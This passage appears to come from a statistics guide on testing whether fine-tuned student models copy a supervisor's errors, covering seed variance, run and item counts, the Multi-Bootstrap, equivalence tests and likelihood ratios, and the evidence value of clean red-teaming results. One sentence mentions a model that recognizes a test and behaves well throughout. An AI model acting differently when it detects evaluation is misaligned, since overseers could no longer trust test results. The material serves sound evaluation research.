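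Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten models with one another's data orders. A model's original score did not predict how well its initial weights or its data order would work in other combinations, so good initial weights alone did not explain why a seed did well.

One experiment compared pretraining with fine-tuning by fine-tuning seven of the models 14 times each, changing only the data order. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in accuracy. Those seven models had been chosen to cover all the tiers, which exaggerates the differences between models. To correct for this, a second experiment used 43 randomly chosen models with ten fine-tuning runs each. The share fell to 73.6%, which is the better estimate for a typical model in this setup.

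### Why the two studies differ on fine-tuning seeds

In the 2019 experiment, the fine-tuning seed changed accuracy by as much as 72 points on one kind of sentence, while in the 2026 experiment it usually made little difference. Part of the explanation is that Yang and Park report a share of the variance, not its absolute size. A fine-tuning seed can have a large effect and still account for less of the variance than the pretraining seed. McCoy and colleagues could not calculate such a share because they had only one pretrained model.

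But the absolute sizes also differ. Among the 43 random models, fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 17 for BERT on subject-object swaps. This may be because BERT is a boundary case for these swaps, with enough knowledge of syntax to solve them but no strong tendency to use it. In Yang and Park's first experiment, the three boundary models varied by 17 to 21 points across 14 fine-tuning runs, and each had runs on both sides of the 0.205 threshold. The two bad models varied by 5 points or less.

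The procedures also differed. McCoy and colleagues gave each run a new classifier with random weights, whereas Yang and Park changed only the data order. Yang and Park recorded the highest accuracy each run reached during fine-tuning, which hides some of the variation in final accuracy.

Sellam and colleagues made a more direct comparison by pretraining BERT 25 times and fine-tuning each copy five times. On sentences where shallow rules fail, two models agreed on 88.3% of answers if they came from the same pretrained copy and 81.9% if they came from different copies. Accuracy on these sentences varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. McCoy and colleagues' conjecture was therefore right, and both sources of variation are too large to ignore.

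Recent evidence from larger models is more limited but consistent with this. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed affected the accuracy of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model more than any change to the data or the training recipe did. The model reasoned in the same language with all three seeds. It may have been unusually sensitive to the seed because it was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each word.

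### Experiments with one pretrained base

Most experiments start every fine-tuning run from the same pretrained model, the *base*, because pretraining another is too expensive. Even papers about pretraining often run each method only once. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method, and its own main experiments used three.

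Adding fine-tuning runs can't make up for having only one base. In Yang and Park's random sample, the standard deviation was 3.6 points between bases and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs from the same base. A single fine-tuning run therefore estimates the average result of the whole procedure with a standard error of √(3.6² + 2.1²), or 4.2 points. Averaging ten runs from one base reduces the standard error only to 3.7 points, while averaging one run from each of ten bases reduces it to 1.3.

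This problem affects a test of imitation less than these figures suggest, because the test compares two students. If both start from the same base, subtracting their rates removes any effect the base has on both, but not the base's particular tendency to copy. A base with a clear internal concept of correctness might produce students that ignore the supervisor's errors, while another base with the same pretraining loss might produce students that learn them.

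Which training runs are needed depends on the claim. For a company that will fine-tune only its current base model, repeated fine-tuning runs on that model are enough. For a claim about a method in general, researchers can use public families of models that differ only in their seed. Sellam and colleagues released 25 copies of BERT, and Pythia, a set of open language models, includes ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. When Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters to combine two separately learned facts, accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across seeds. Using models from different developers tests a broader claim, but it mixes the effect of the seed with the effects of data and architecture.

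### The variance of the gap

In the usual design, every run of both students answers the same divergence items, so runs and items are *crossed*. Psychologists have the same design when two groups of people respond to the same set of words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the standard error for this case. For an imitation test with S runs per arm (S of the student and S of the reference student) and n divergence items, their formula becomes

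variance of the estimated gap = 2V_run/S + V_item/n + 2V_mix/(Sn)

- V_run is the variance between runs in the error-copying rate. It is high if some runs copy much more than others.
- V_item is the variance between items in the size of the gap. It is high if students copy some of the supervisor's errors and ignore others.
- V_mix is the interaction between runs and items, together with any randomness in the answers. It is high if different runs copy different errors, even when they copy equally many.

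The formula assumes that V_run and V_mix are the same for both students. If they aren't, each doubled variance becomes the sum of the two students' variances.

Adding items reduces the second and third terms but not the first. With three runs per arm and a between-run standard deviation of 0.10, V_run is 0.01 and the first term is 0.02/3. The standard error therefore can't fall below 8.2 points, however many items the students answer. At that minimum, a true gap of 10 points is only 1.22 standard errors, and the test's power is about 23%.

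To reach 80% power, the gap must be 2.80 standard errors. With unlimited items, this gives

S = 2 × 7.85 × V_run / D²

where D is the true gap. For a gap and a between-run standard deviation that are both 0.10, S is 15.7, so the experiment needs about 16 runs per arm.

These figures use the normal approximation, which assumes that the experimenter knows the between-run spread. In practice, the experimenter must estimate the spread from the same few runs, and a t-test accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. The t-test has about 16% power with three runs per arm and needs 17 runs per arm to reach 80%.

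*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to the spread in its own experiments. Detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per arm, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about a hundred. The imitation example also needs 16 per arm because the number of seeds depends only on the ratio of the spread to the gap.

| Between-run standard deviation | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
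|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 runs | 4 runs | 1 run |
| 10 points | 63 runs | 16 runs | 4 runs |
| 17 points (BERT on swaps) | 182 runs | 46 runs | 12 runs |

The table gives the number of runs per arm needed for 80% power with unlimited items, again using the normal approximation. A t-test needs one or two more runs per arm in each case.

### Maximum attainable power

Real tests have a limited number of items, so all three terms count. Suppose V_run is 0.01 as before, V_item is 0.04 (the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across items), and V_mix is 0.10. The power to detect a 10-point gap is then as follows.

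| Runs per arm | 20 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 29% | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 16 | 36% | 66% | 79% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 61% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With three runs, increasing the number of items from 100 to 1,000 adds only 2 percentage points of power, while increasing the number of runs from three to ten with 100 items adds 29. Having too few items also limits power, which cannot exceed 61% with 20 items, however many runs are used.

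Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed that this limit applies to psychology experiments. If the set of stimuli stays the same, power approaches a maximum below 100% as participants are added, and that maximum can be low. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, explain that as the number of participants or stimuli gets smaller, the required number of the other rises quickly and eventually becomes infinite. In their example, a study of how fast people recognize words, 40 participants need to see 83 words, while 65 participants need only 50.

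An imitation test with the values above needs at least 16 runs per arm and at least 32 divergence items to reach 80% power. The minimum for each assumes an unlimited supply of the other, so the test needs more than the minimum of at least one. The best balance depends on what runs and items cost, and is left to the complete power calculation.

**Analysing one number per run.** The simplest correct analysis is to calculate each run's error-copying rate and compare the two arms' rates with a t-test. Ten runs per arm give 20 observations, even if each run answered a thousand items. Treating the answers as 20,000 independent observations would ignore the variance between runs, V_run, and produce far too many false positives.

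Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that what the t-test covers depends on whether the runs share test items. If every run answers a fresh sample of items, the spread between the rates includes the noise from both runs and items. If all runs share one test set, as they normally do, the spread leaves out V_item, and the conclusion applies to new runs on those items but not to new items. To draw a conclusion about a supervisor's errors in general, the experimenter must add the item term to the variance or resample the items.

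### Estimating the spread and reducing it

All these calculations need a value for the between-run standard deviation, which a small pilot estimates imprecisely. If the rates are roughly normal, an estimate from six runs has a 95% interval from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate. The required number of runs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the true requirement could be from 0.4 to 6 times the calculated one. With a three-run pilot, it could be from 0.3 to 40 times.

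*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimates how many seeds speech recognition experiments need, based on six training runs per setting, and describes its estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude. One measure of unequal performance between accents would have needed 94 seeds, which the paper calls "more than anyone will train". For another measure, the requirement fell from five seeds to one when the training data roughly doubled. It is therefore risky to reuse a spread measured in another experiment, even when the model and the task are the same.

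Part of the observed variance between runs, V_mix/n, comes from the limited number of items, and a planner who wants V_run alone should subtract it. Subtracting the full binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n, would remove too much, because some of that variance comes from items that are hard for every run. Knopov and Shvai found a collection of models in which the binomial variance was larger than the observed variance between runs.

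Pairing can reduce the number of runs. If each student is paired with a reference student from the same base, and their rates have correlation ρ across bases, the first term of the variance becomes 2V_run(1 − ρ)/S. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the requirement from 16 pairs to 8. Sellam and colleagues used pairing to test whether doubling the length of BERT's pretraining improves it. On the sentence-implication task, the average gain was only 0.7 points and the ranges of plausible scores overlapped heavily. Five pairs still gave a P value below 0.001 because the longer training helped almost every time.

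Using the same seed number for both students doesn't guarantee such a correlation. Two students with different labels may diverge early in training, after which a shared data order has little effect. The experimenter should estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. The experimenter should also set a rule in advance for dropping failed runs. Discarding only the students that copy heavily, because they look like failed training, will lead the experimenter to underestimate the gap.

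### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues developed the *Multi-Bootstrap* to calculate the combined uncertainty from runs and items. It redraws both with replacement, whereas an ordinary bootstrap redraws only the items.

The data from an imitation test form two grids, one for each kind of student. Each row is a divergence item and each column is a training run. A cell contains 1 if that run gave the supervisor's wrong answer to that item and 0 otherwise.

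1. Draw n items with replacement from the n divergence items. Use this same draw for every run of both students.
2. Draw S runs with replacement. If each student shares a base with a reference student, draw the pairs. If the two sets of runs are unrelated, draw from each set separately.
3. Calculate the error-copying rate of each drawn run on the drawn items, then average the rates for each kind of student.
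4. Subtract the reference students' average from the students' average. The result is one simulated imitation gap.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times. Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions.

The middle 95% of the simulated gaps is an approximate 95% confidence interval. The share of simulated gaps at or below zero is a one-sided P value for the hypothesis that training on the supervisor's labels adds no copying. If each base has several fine-tuning runs, the experimenter averages the runs from each base before drawing bases in the second step, so that ten runs from one base don't count as ten independent runs.

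Leaving out either kind of draw can reverse the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of making BERT associate occupations less strongly with one gender. Both used text with randomly swapped pronouns, one throughout training and the other only at the end. They tested 25 models of each kind on 60 occupations. Using this text from the start seemed to work better.

| What the bootstrap draws | P value |
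|---|---|
| Models only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Models and occupations | 0.132 |

Under the correct analysis, the difference could easily come from the particular models and occupations. Treating the 60 occupations as fixed would have made the improvement appear highly significant.

The bootstrap doesn't work well with very few runs. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that the numbers of runs and items are both large. With three runs, a draw picks the same run three times with probability 1/9, and the simulated gaps underestimate the between-run part of the variance by a third, which makes the intervals up to 18% too narrow. With ten runs, they are at most 5% too narrow. With one run, the bootstrap cannot estimate the spread between runs and treats it as zero, so the interval describes only that model.

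### When the runs fall into two groups

The average gap is a good summary if all runs copy to a similar degree, but it is misleading if some runs imitate the supervisor completely and the others don't copy at all. Suppose the reference student makes 30% of the supervisor's errors. One method produces students that each copy a fifth of the errors and make 30% of the rest, so every student has an error-copying rate of 44%. Another method produces a complete imitator in one run out of five and an intent-following student in the other four, so its average rate is also 44% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 30%).

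Both methods have an average gap of 14 points, but they pose different risks. With the second, no student has a gap near 14 points. Four out of five developers get a student with no added copying, and the fifth gets one that repeats every mistake. For this method, the share of runs that imitate is more informative than the average.

This kind of split does occur in neural networks. McCoy and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks learned from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. For some network designs, some runs strongly preferred one rule and others strongly preferred the other. In another experiment they cite, 50 networks all scored above 99% on ordinary test items, but their accuracy on one set of unusual items ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. Both experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. Yang and Park's 278 models instead formed a continuous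 range, and their division into four tiers is only a convenience. An experimenter should therefore plot the rates of individual runs before deciding that there are two groups.

The number of runs needed also depends on the choice of summary. In the example with one imitator in five, the standard deviation between runs is 28 points, so detecting the average gap with 80% power takes about 32 runs per arm. But if each run is tested on enough items to identify a complete imitator, eight runs of the student have an 83% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.8⁸).

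If the experimenter compares each of eight runs separately with the reference student at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 34%. Dividing the significance level by the number of runs, which gives about 0.6% per run, keeps that chance below 5%. The stricter level requires more items per run, but the increase is modest because complete imitation is so easy to detect.

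A small number of training runs can easily miss a rare group. In Yang and Park's experiment, 5.4% of the models were in the top two tiers. A team that pretrained only five models would have had a 76% chance of getting none in those tiers, and could have concluded that this kind of model never learns the task.

### When every run looks clean

If S independent runs all show no sign of imitation, the experimenter can still calculate how common imitating runs might be. Let q be the share of runs that imitate. The probability that S runs include no imitator is (1 − q)^S. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

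upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/S)

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the share that imitate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five runs without an imitator are therefore compatible with a method that produces one almost half the time. For ten or more runs, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 runs, too many for almost any fine-tuning experiment on a large model.

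The table assumes that the experimenter recognizes every imitating run. If the test on each run detects imitation only 80% of the time, some runs that look clean may be imitators, and the experimenter must divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it to 56% for five runs and 32% for ten. The bound therefore also depends on the number of items per run, which affects how often the test detects imitation. The experimenter also has to define an imitating run in advance, for example as one with a gap above 20 points, because "no run imitated" could otherwise mean only that no run imitated completely.

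The runs must also be independent. Yang and Park pretrained some models on data that kept the two groups of cities apart and then trained them on data that connected the groups. None of 25 fine-tuning runs from these models learned to answer the mixed questions, and the paper gives an upper bound of 11% on the success rate. But the 25 runs came from only five base models, with five runs each. If runs from the same base model tend to succeed or fail together, as the 73.6% figure suggests, the experiment provides little more information than five independent runs would, and the bound is closer to 45%.

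In the extreme case, all the runs start from a single base. Ten clean fine-tuning runs then put an upper bound of 26% on the share of imitators among further runs from that base. As evidence about other bases, the ten runs count as only one clean result, which gives an upper bound of 95%.

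## What a null result shows

The bound on imitating runs is only as reliable as the test applied to each run. Lengersdorff and Lamm explain in *Powerful Myths* that power alone does not give the probability that an effect exists. Calculating that probability requires Bayes' rule, which also uses a *prior*, the probability assigned to imitation before the test.

Suppose a developer thinks a student is equally likely to imitate its supervisor or not, where "imitates" means having a gap of the size the test was planned to detect. Among 200 such students, 100 imitate. A test with 20% power and a 5% false-positive rate misses 80 of the imitators and correctly gives a null result for 95 of the others. Of the 175 students with a null result, 80 are imitators, or 46%, which is barely below the 50% the developer started with. With 95% power, the test misses only 5 imitators, and the probability of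 imitation after a null result drops to 5%.

For any prior P and false-positive rate α,

probability of imitation after a null result = P(1 − power) / [P(1 − power) + (1 − P)(1 − α)]

| Power | Prior 20% | Prior 50% | Prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| 50% | 12% | 34% | 68% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

The test with 20 divergence items had about 19% power against a 15-point gap, so it belongs in the first row. A null result from such an underpowered test is barely any evidence that a student doesn't imitate its supervisor. A significant result is fair evidence that it does, because imitators produce one 20% of the time and other students 5% of the time, which raises an even prior of imitation to 80%.

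The table is for a reader who knows only that the result was not significant. The estimate itself is more informative, and it can favor imitation even when the result is null. If a test has 80% power, the suspected gap is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate of 1.9 standard errors is not significant (P = 0.057), but it is about four times as probable if the student imitates as if it doesn't, which raises an even prior on imitation to 80%. An estimate of zero is also not significant, but it is about 50 times as probable if the student doesn't imitate, which lowers the same prior to 2%.

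Significant results also vary in how strongly they support a real effect. Colquhoun (2017) calculates in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* that a P value of exactly 0.05 gives odds of only about 3 to 1 in favour of a real effect, while many readers would assume 19 to 1. The Psychonomic Society's *We want more power* describes a significant result from a low-powered experiment that favoured a real effect by 9.3 to 1, and one from a high-powered experiment that favoured it by only 1.83 to 1.

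### Power calculated from the observed gap

Researchers with a null result sometimes calculate the test's power afterward, treating the observed gap as the true gap. If this *observed power* is high, they take the null result as good evidence of no effect. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) lists 19 journals with articles that recommended power calculations after the experiment, and at least two journals had a policy of asking authors for them.

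Observed power adds no information to the P value. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is calculated by replacing D/s in the earlier power formula with z, the observed gap divided by its standard error. The P value also depends only on z, so each P value corresponds to exactly one observed power. A P value of 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, and larger P values give less, so a nonsignificant result can never have high observed power.

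In the test with 20 divergence items, z was 1.08, which gives a P value of 0.28 and an observed power of 19%. Observed power is calculated from the gap found in the test, here 15 points, so it adds no information to the P value. The earlier power calculation for a 15-point gap also gave 19%, but a planner who chose that gap before the test could have learned from the calculation that 20 items were too few.

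Observed power also ranks null results in the wrong order. Two tests could both estimate a gap of 10 points, one with a standard error of 5.2 and the other 10. The first would have an observed power of 48% and the second 17%, so ranking by observed power would make the first better evidence of no copying. But the first has a P value of 0.054 and a 95% interval from −0.2 to +20.2 points, so it is the stronger evidence *for* copying. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

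They make a similar criticism of a calculation that looks more sensible, which uses the observed noise but takes the effect size from what would matter in practice. In their example, an estimate of 2 has a standard error of 1.03 and just misses significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data don't rule out a true value of 4. The test's 97% power to detect that value wrongly suggests that they do, because the power calculation ignores where the estimate fell.

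Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) correctly argues that the warnings about observed power do not make every power analysis after data collection invalid. If a paper reports only "no significant imitation", a reader can calculate the test's power against a gap chosen independently of the result, and then use the table above. But if the paper gives the estimate and its standard error, the reader has better options.

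### Comparing the interval with the smallest gap that matters

The simplest option is to look at the upper end of the confidence interval. The experimenter fixes the smallest gap that matters before the test, calculates the gap and its 95% interval, and checks whether the whole interval lies below the chosen value. With a limit of 10 points, five possible results look like this:

| Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant? | Conclusion |
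|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9 | −16 to +20 | no | undecided |
| 2 points | 3 | −4 to +8 | no | any copying is below the limit |
| 6 points | 1.5 | +3 to +9 | yes | some copying, below the limit |
| 12 points | 4 | +4 to +20 | yes | some copying, perhaps above the limit |
| 20 points | 4 | +12 to +28 | yes | copying above the limit |

The first two results have the same estimate and are both null, but only the second supports the claim that there is no important imitation. The third is significant but also supports that claim. *NOLLI* (2026), which presents a set of puzzles in English and Korean, gives a real example of the third case. It reports that McNemar's test found a significant difference between the two languages for four models, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, well within the 10-point limit that the benchmark's designers had adopted.

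In the fourth row, the gap is significantly above zero and the experimenter has failed to show that it is below 10 points, but this doesn't show that it is above 10. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, warn against this inference. They recommend concluding that an effect is too large only if the 95% interval lies entirely beyond the limit, and small enough only if the 90% interval lies entirely within it. Any other result is inconclusive. The narrower interval is legitimate for the second conclusion because both of its ends must lie within the limit, and adding the test for large effects doesn't reduce the power to show that an effect is small enough.

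A confidence interval is reliable only if its standard error accounts for related items and, when the claim is about a method, for variation between training runs. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

The other weak point is the equivalence margin. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a margin set too small leaves the test with little power, while one set too large makes the conclusion meaningless. It adds that nobody knows how much bias comes from choosing the margin after seeing the data.

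### Making imitation the hypothesis to reject

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no imitation unless the data show otherwise. A *non-inferiority test* reverses this. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as some margin Δ, so the developer needs enough evidence to reject imitation. Too few items or too much noise makes that rejection less likely, which removes the incentive to run a small experiment.

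1. Choose Δ, the smallest gap that matters, before collecting data.
2. Measure the gap and its standard error.
3. Subtract the measured gap from Δ and divide by the standard error.
4. If the result is above 1.645, reject the hypothesis that the gap is Δ or more. This is a one-sided test at the 5% level, and it gives the same answer as checking that the upper end of the 90% interval is below Δ.

Suppose a student and a reference student each answer 260 divergence items. The student repeats 32% of the supervisor's errors, the reference student makes 30% of them, and Δ is 10 points. The standard error is 4.06 points, so the ratio is (10 − 2) / 4.06, or about 1.97, and the student passes. At 34%, the ratio would be about 1.5 and the student would fail, even though the 4-point gap would be far from significant in an ordinary test.

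An *equivalence test* also rejects gaps below −Δ. The usual version runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one at each limit. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers who care about only one direction can run just that test. One test is normally enough for imitation, because a student that copies less than the reference student isn't a problem.

If both students have the same true error-copying rate p, the number of divergence items each must answer is

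n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

With z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.84 for 80% power, the first factor is 6.18. A rate of 30% and a margin of 10 points give 6.18 × 0.42 / 0.01, or about 260 items. If the true gap is δ instead of zero, the test has to resolve a smaller difference, Δ − δ, and the number of items needed rises steeply.

| Margin | Items if the true gap is zero | Items if the true gap is half the margin |
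|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 65 | 279 |
| 10 points | 260 | 1,082 |
| 5 points | 1,039 | 4,248 |

Pairing reduces the number of items needed. For a paired test with no true gap, the formula becomes 6.18ψ/Δ², where ψ is again the share of discordant items. If the two students differ only by the 11% flip rate that Goel and colleagues measured, a 10-point margin requires about 68 items. Only seven or eight of those would be discordant, so the normal approximation is rough and an exact calculation would be safer.

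*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the paired formula to check claims that compressing a model leaves its quality unchanged. In one case, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their results differed on 17.7% of the problems, but the differences nearly cancelled out. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, which is too few for a two-sided test. Lakens's formula gives about 3,780, because it replaces z_β with z_β/2, or 1.28, to account for the estimate missing on either side. With 2,730 problems, the chance of passing both halves of the two-sided test is about 60%, not 80%. Singh also examined 16 published claims of equivalence between compressed and original models, and none had stated a margin in advance.

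Whether a test finds equivalence can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared designs for the part of a language model that chooses which subnetworks process each word. Five of 10 pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss, and all 10 were with a margin of 0.03.

Reversing the hypotheses stops small samples from making the test easier to pass, but badly run experiments can still make it easier. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes a drug trial whose randomization is so badly broken that both groups receive the same half-and-half mixture of the two drugs. The groups then have the same results, so the new drug passes a non-inferiority test regardless of its real effect. The same would happen if a data-loading error gave both students the same blend of labels.

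Milder faults also shrink the measured gap, but by less. Suppose a scoring program replaces 30% of all answers with random ones. A true gap of 14 points then appears as 9.8. With enough items, the student wrongly passes a test with a 10-point margin, and collecting more data makes that wrong conclusion more certain.

The usual protection is to show that the experiment could have detected a difference, a property statisticians call *assay sensitivity*. The study of routing designs included one design outside the group, and its 90% interval was −0.041 to −0.025, entirely below zero, so the measurement could detect differences. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the interval also includes −0.03, the margin at which all ten pairs passed. In a test of imitation, the student built to copy provides this check. With a reference rate of 30%, its gap should be near 70 points, but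 it would come out as 49 with the faulty scoring program.

If a company compares each new student with the last one it accepted, small gaps can add up, a problem drug researchers call biocreep. With a 5-point margin each time, five students in a row can pass while the total gap grows to 25 points. Comparing every student with the reference student prevents this.

### Comparing two specified students

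A likelihood ratio requires the experimenter to describe both kinds of student in numbers. Suppose the intent-following student makes 30% of the supervisor's errors, and the imitating student, which copies a fifth of them, makes 44%. Each time the student under test repeats the supervisor's error, the odds of imitation are multiplied by 0.44/0.30, or 1.47. Each time it avoids the error, they are multiplied by 0.56/0.70, or 0.8. After n divergence items with x repeated errors,

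likelihood ratio = 1.47^x × 0.8^(n − x)

The ratio measures how strongly the data favour one description over the other. Richard Royall called this the *law of likelihood*, a name that goes back to Ian Hacking. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) quotes it in full. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the posterior odds, so people with different priors can use the same result.

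The average evidence from each item can be worked out in advance. If the student really follows intent, with error rate p₀, and the imitating student's rate would be p₁, an item shifts the logarithm of the odds against imitation by an average of

p₀ ln(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)]

If intent-following predicts a rate of 30% and imitation predicts 44%, each item from an intent-following student adds an average of 0.041 to the log odds against imitation. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 against imitation requires a total of ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 73 items on average.

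| Imitating student's error-copying rate | Average evidence per item | Items for 20 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.0056 | 533 |
| 40% | 0.022 | 139 |
| 44% | 0.041 | 73 |
| 65% | 0.25 | 12 |
| 98% | 2.1 | 2 |

These figures are averages, and individual tests vary widely. With 73 items, an intent-following student has roughly a one-in-eight chance of repeating so many errors that the ratio favours imitation. The calculation also treats the 30% as known. If the reference student's rate is uncertain, the experimenter can use only the discordant pairs. These should split evenly without copying and about 81% to 19% with it, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 13 discordant pairs on average.

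The ratio's main limitation is that it compares only the two students described. If a student repeats 102 of 300 errors, or 34%, the data favour the 30% student over the 44% student by about 167 to 1, but they also favour a 35% student over the 30% student by almost 3 to 1. The result is therefore very strong evidence against substantial copying, but also slight evidence for a small amount.

Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) raises a related objection. If someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck, the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds fits the draw 52 times better than the hypothesis of a normal deck. Some trick deck will always fit better, whatever card turns up. Royall answered that the evidence does favour the trick deck, but that its low prior makes it unbelievable. This does little to help someone reading a test report, because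 the same freedom to choose a hypothesis after seeing the data lets an experimenter pick an imitating student that the data happen to contradict. Writing down both rates before the test prevents this, and reporting the ratio for several imitating rates shows which amounts of copying the data have ruled out.

### When the behaviour is rare

Developers also rely on null results in *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) presents a theorem about how much a developer learns when no prompt succeeds.

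The theorem compares an unsafe model, which produces harm on a share p of prompts, with an acceptable one, which does so on a smaller share rp. Each harmless answer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − p)/(1 − rp). When harm is rare, n harmless answers in a row multiply them by about e^(−np(1 − r)). Now suppose the developer can afford at most N prompts and wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less. Setting n = N and solving for the harm rate gives a boundary:

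p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Below this rate, no zero-harm result from N or fewer prompts can meet the standard. The rate is about 1.4 in 100,000 when N is 100,000, the acceptable model is half as harmful (r = 0.5), and the standard requires only that the odds halve (τ = 0.5).

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and goes back to a 1983 result about studies that observe no bad outcomes. It is useful because it shows when a clean result is informative. If an unsafe model would produce harm on 1% of prompts, 458 harmless answers cut the odds that the tested model is unsafe tenfold. If the rate is 0.1%, harmless answers to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, multiply those odds by only 0.77, which lowers a 50% prior to 44%.

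Kaur also derives the standard τ from the stakes. It equals 1 divided by the product of the prior odds and the harm of releasing an unsafe model relative to that of an unnecessary delay. If the release would be a hundred times as harmful and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The test in this section's opening example would need about 99% power to meet that standard, because a null result at 95% power cuts the odds only by a factor of 19.

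The theorem assumes that the prompts are approximately independent trials. Prompts written in families of 25 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 have an effective sample size of only 29% of their number. A hundred prompts count as one trial if the tester adjusts each one to the last answer. A model that recognizes a test and behaves well throughout violates the assumption even more, because all its answers depend on a single decision. Kaur names adaptive testing as the main open question, since a method that found rare harms more efficiently could move the boundary.

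The formula for a clean result doesn't fit most tests of imitation. A student with a 30% baseline makes about 6 of the supervisor's errors in 20 items even if it copies nothing, and it has less than a 0.1% chance of making none. A null result in these tests is a rate of supervisor errors close to the reference student's, and the right way to weigh it is with the likelihood ratio for two specified students. Copying is also not rare on divergence items, because the experimenter has selected cases where it can show.

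A null result is weaker evidence when the experimenter cannot select the cases where the supervisor errs. Suppose a human supervisor overlooks one kind of security flaw that appears in 1 of every 100,000 programs, and a student copies the mistake every time. On 100,000 randomly chosen programs, this student has a 37% chance of never meeting the flaw. Even if an intent-following student would never make the mistake, a clean result only lowers the probability that the student is imitating its supervisor from a prior of 50% to 27%. Writing 20 programs with the flaw would settle the question with far less work.

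Kaur likewise concludes that in red-teaming, better trials are worth more than additional ones. A single failure of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. An attack that succeeds equally often against both provides none, like a divergence item that every student gets wrong. To measure an attack's success rate against unsafe models, testers need a model that certainly has the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate.

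### The cost of demanding equivalence

If developers had to reject imitation before claiming its absence, many could never make the claim. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed, and a small but harmless true gap can quadruple it again. A claim about a training method also needs repeated runs. With a between-run standard deviation of 10 points and a 10-point margin, this takes at least 13 runs of each student, even with unlimited items.

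Experience in economics suggests that a strict rule would reject a lot of published work. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, reanalysed 876 estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed equivalence tests with lenient margins. The 62 researchers in an accompanying survey thought a failure rate of about 11% to 13% would be acceptable. Fitzgerald's view that the tests are not too demanding is the more convincing one, because margins wide enough to bring the failure rate down to an acceptable level would also class nearly three quarters of published effects in economics as practically zero.

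Any adequate test would need some of these items anyway. Detecting a 10-point gap with a one-sided test at 80% power takes 278 items per student, compared with 260 to rule it out when the true gap is zero. A developer who considers 260 items per student too many would therefore also have too few to detect the gap with 80% power.

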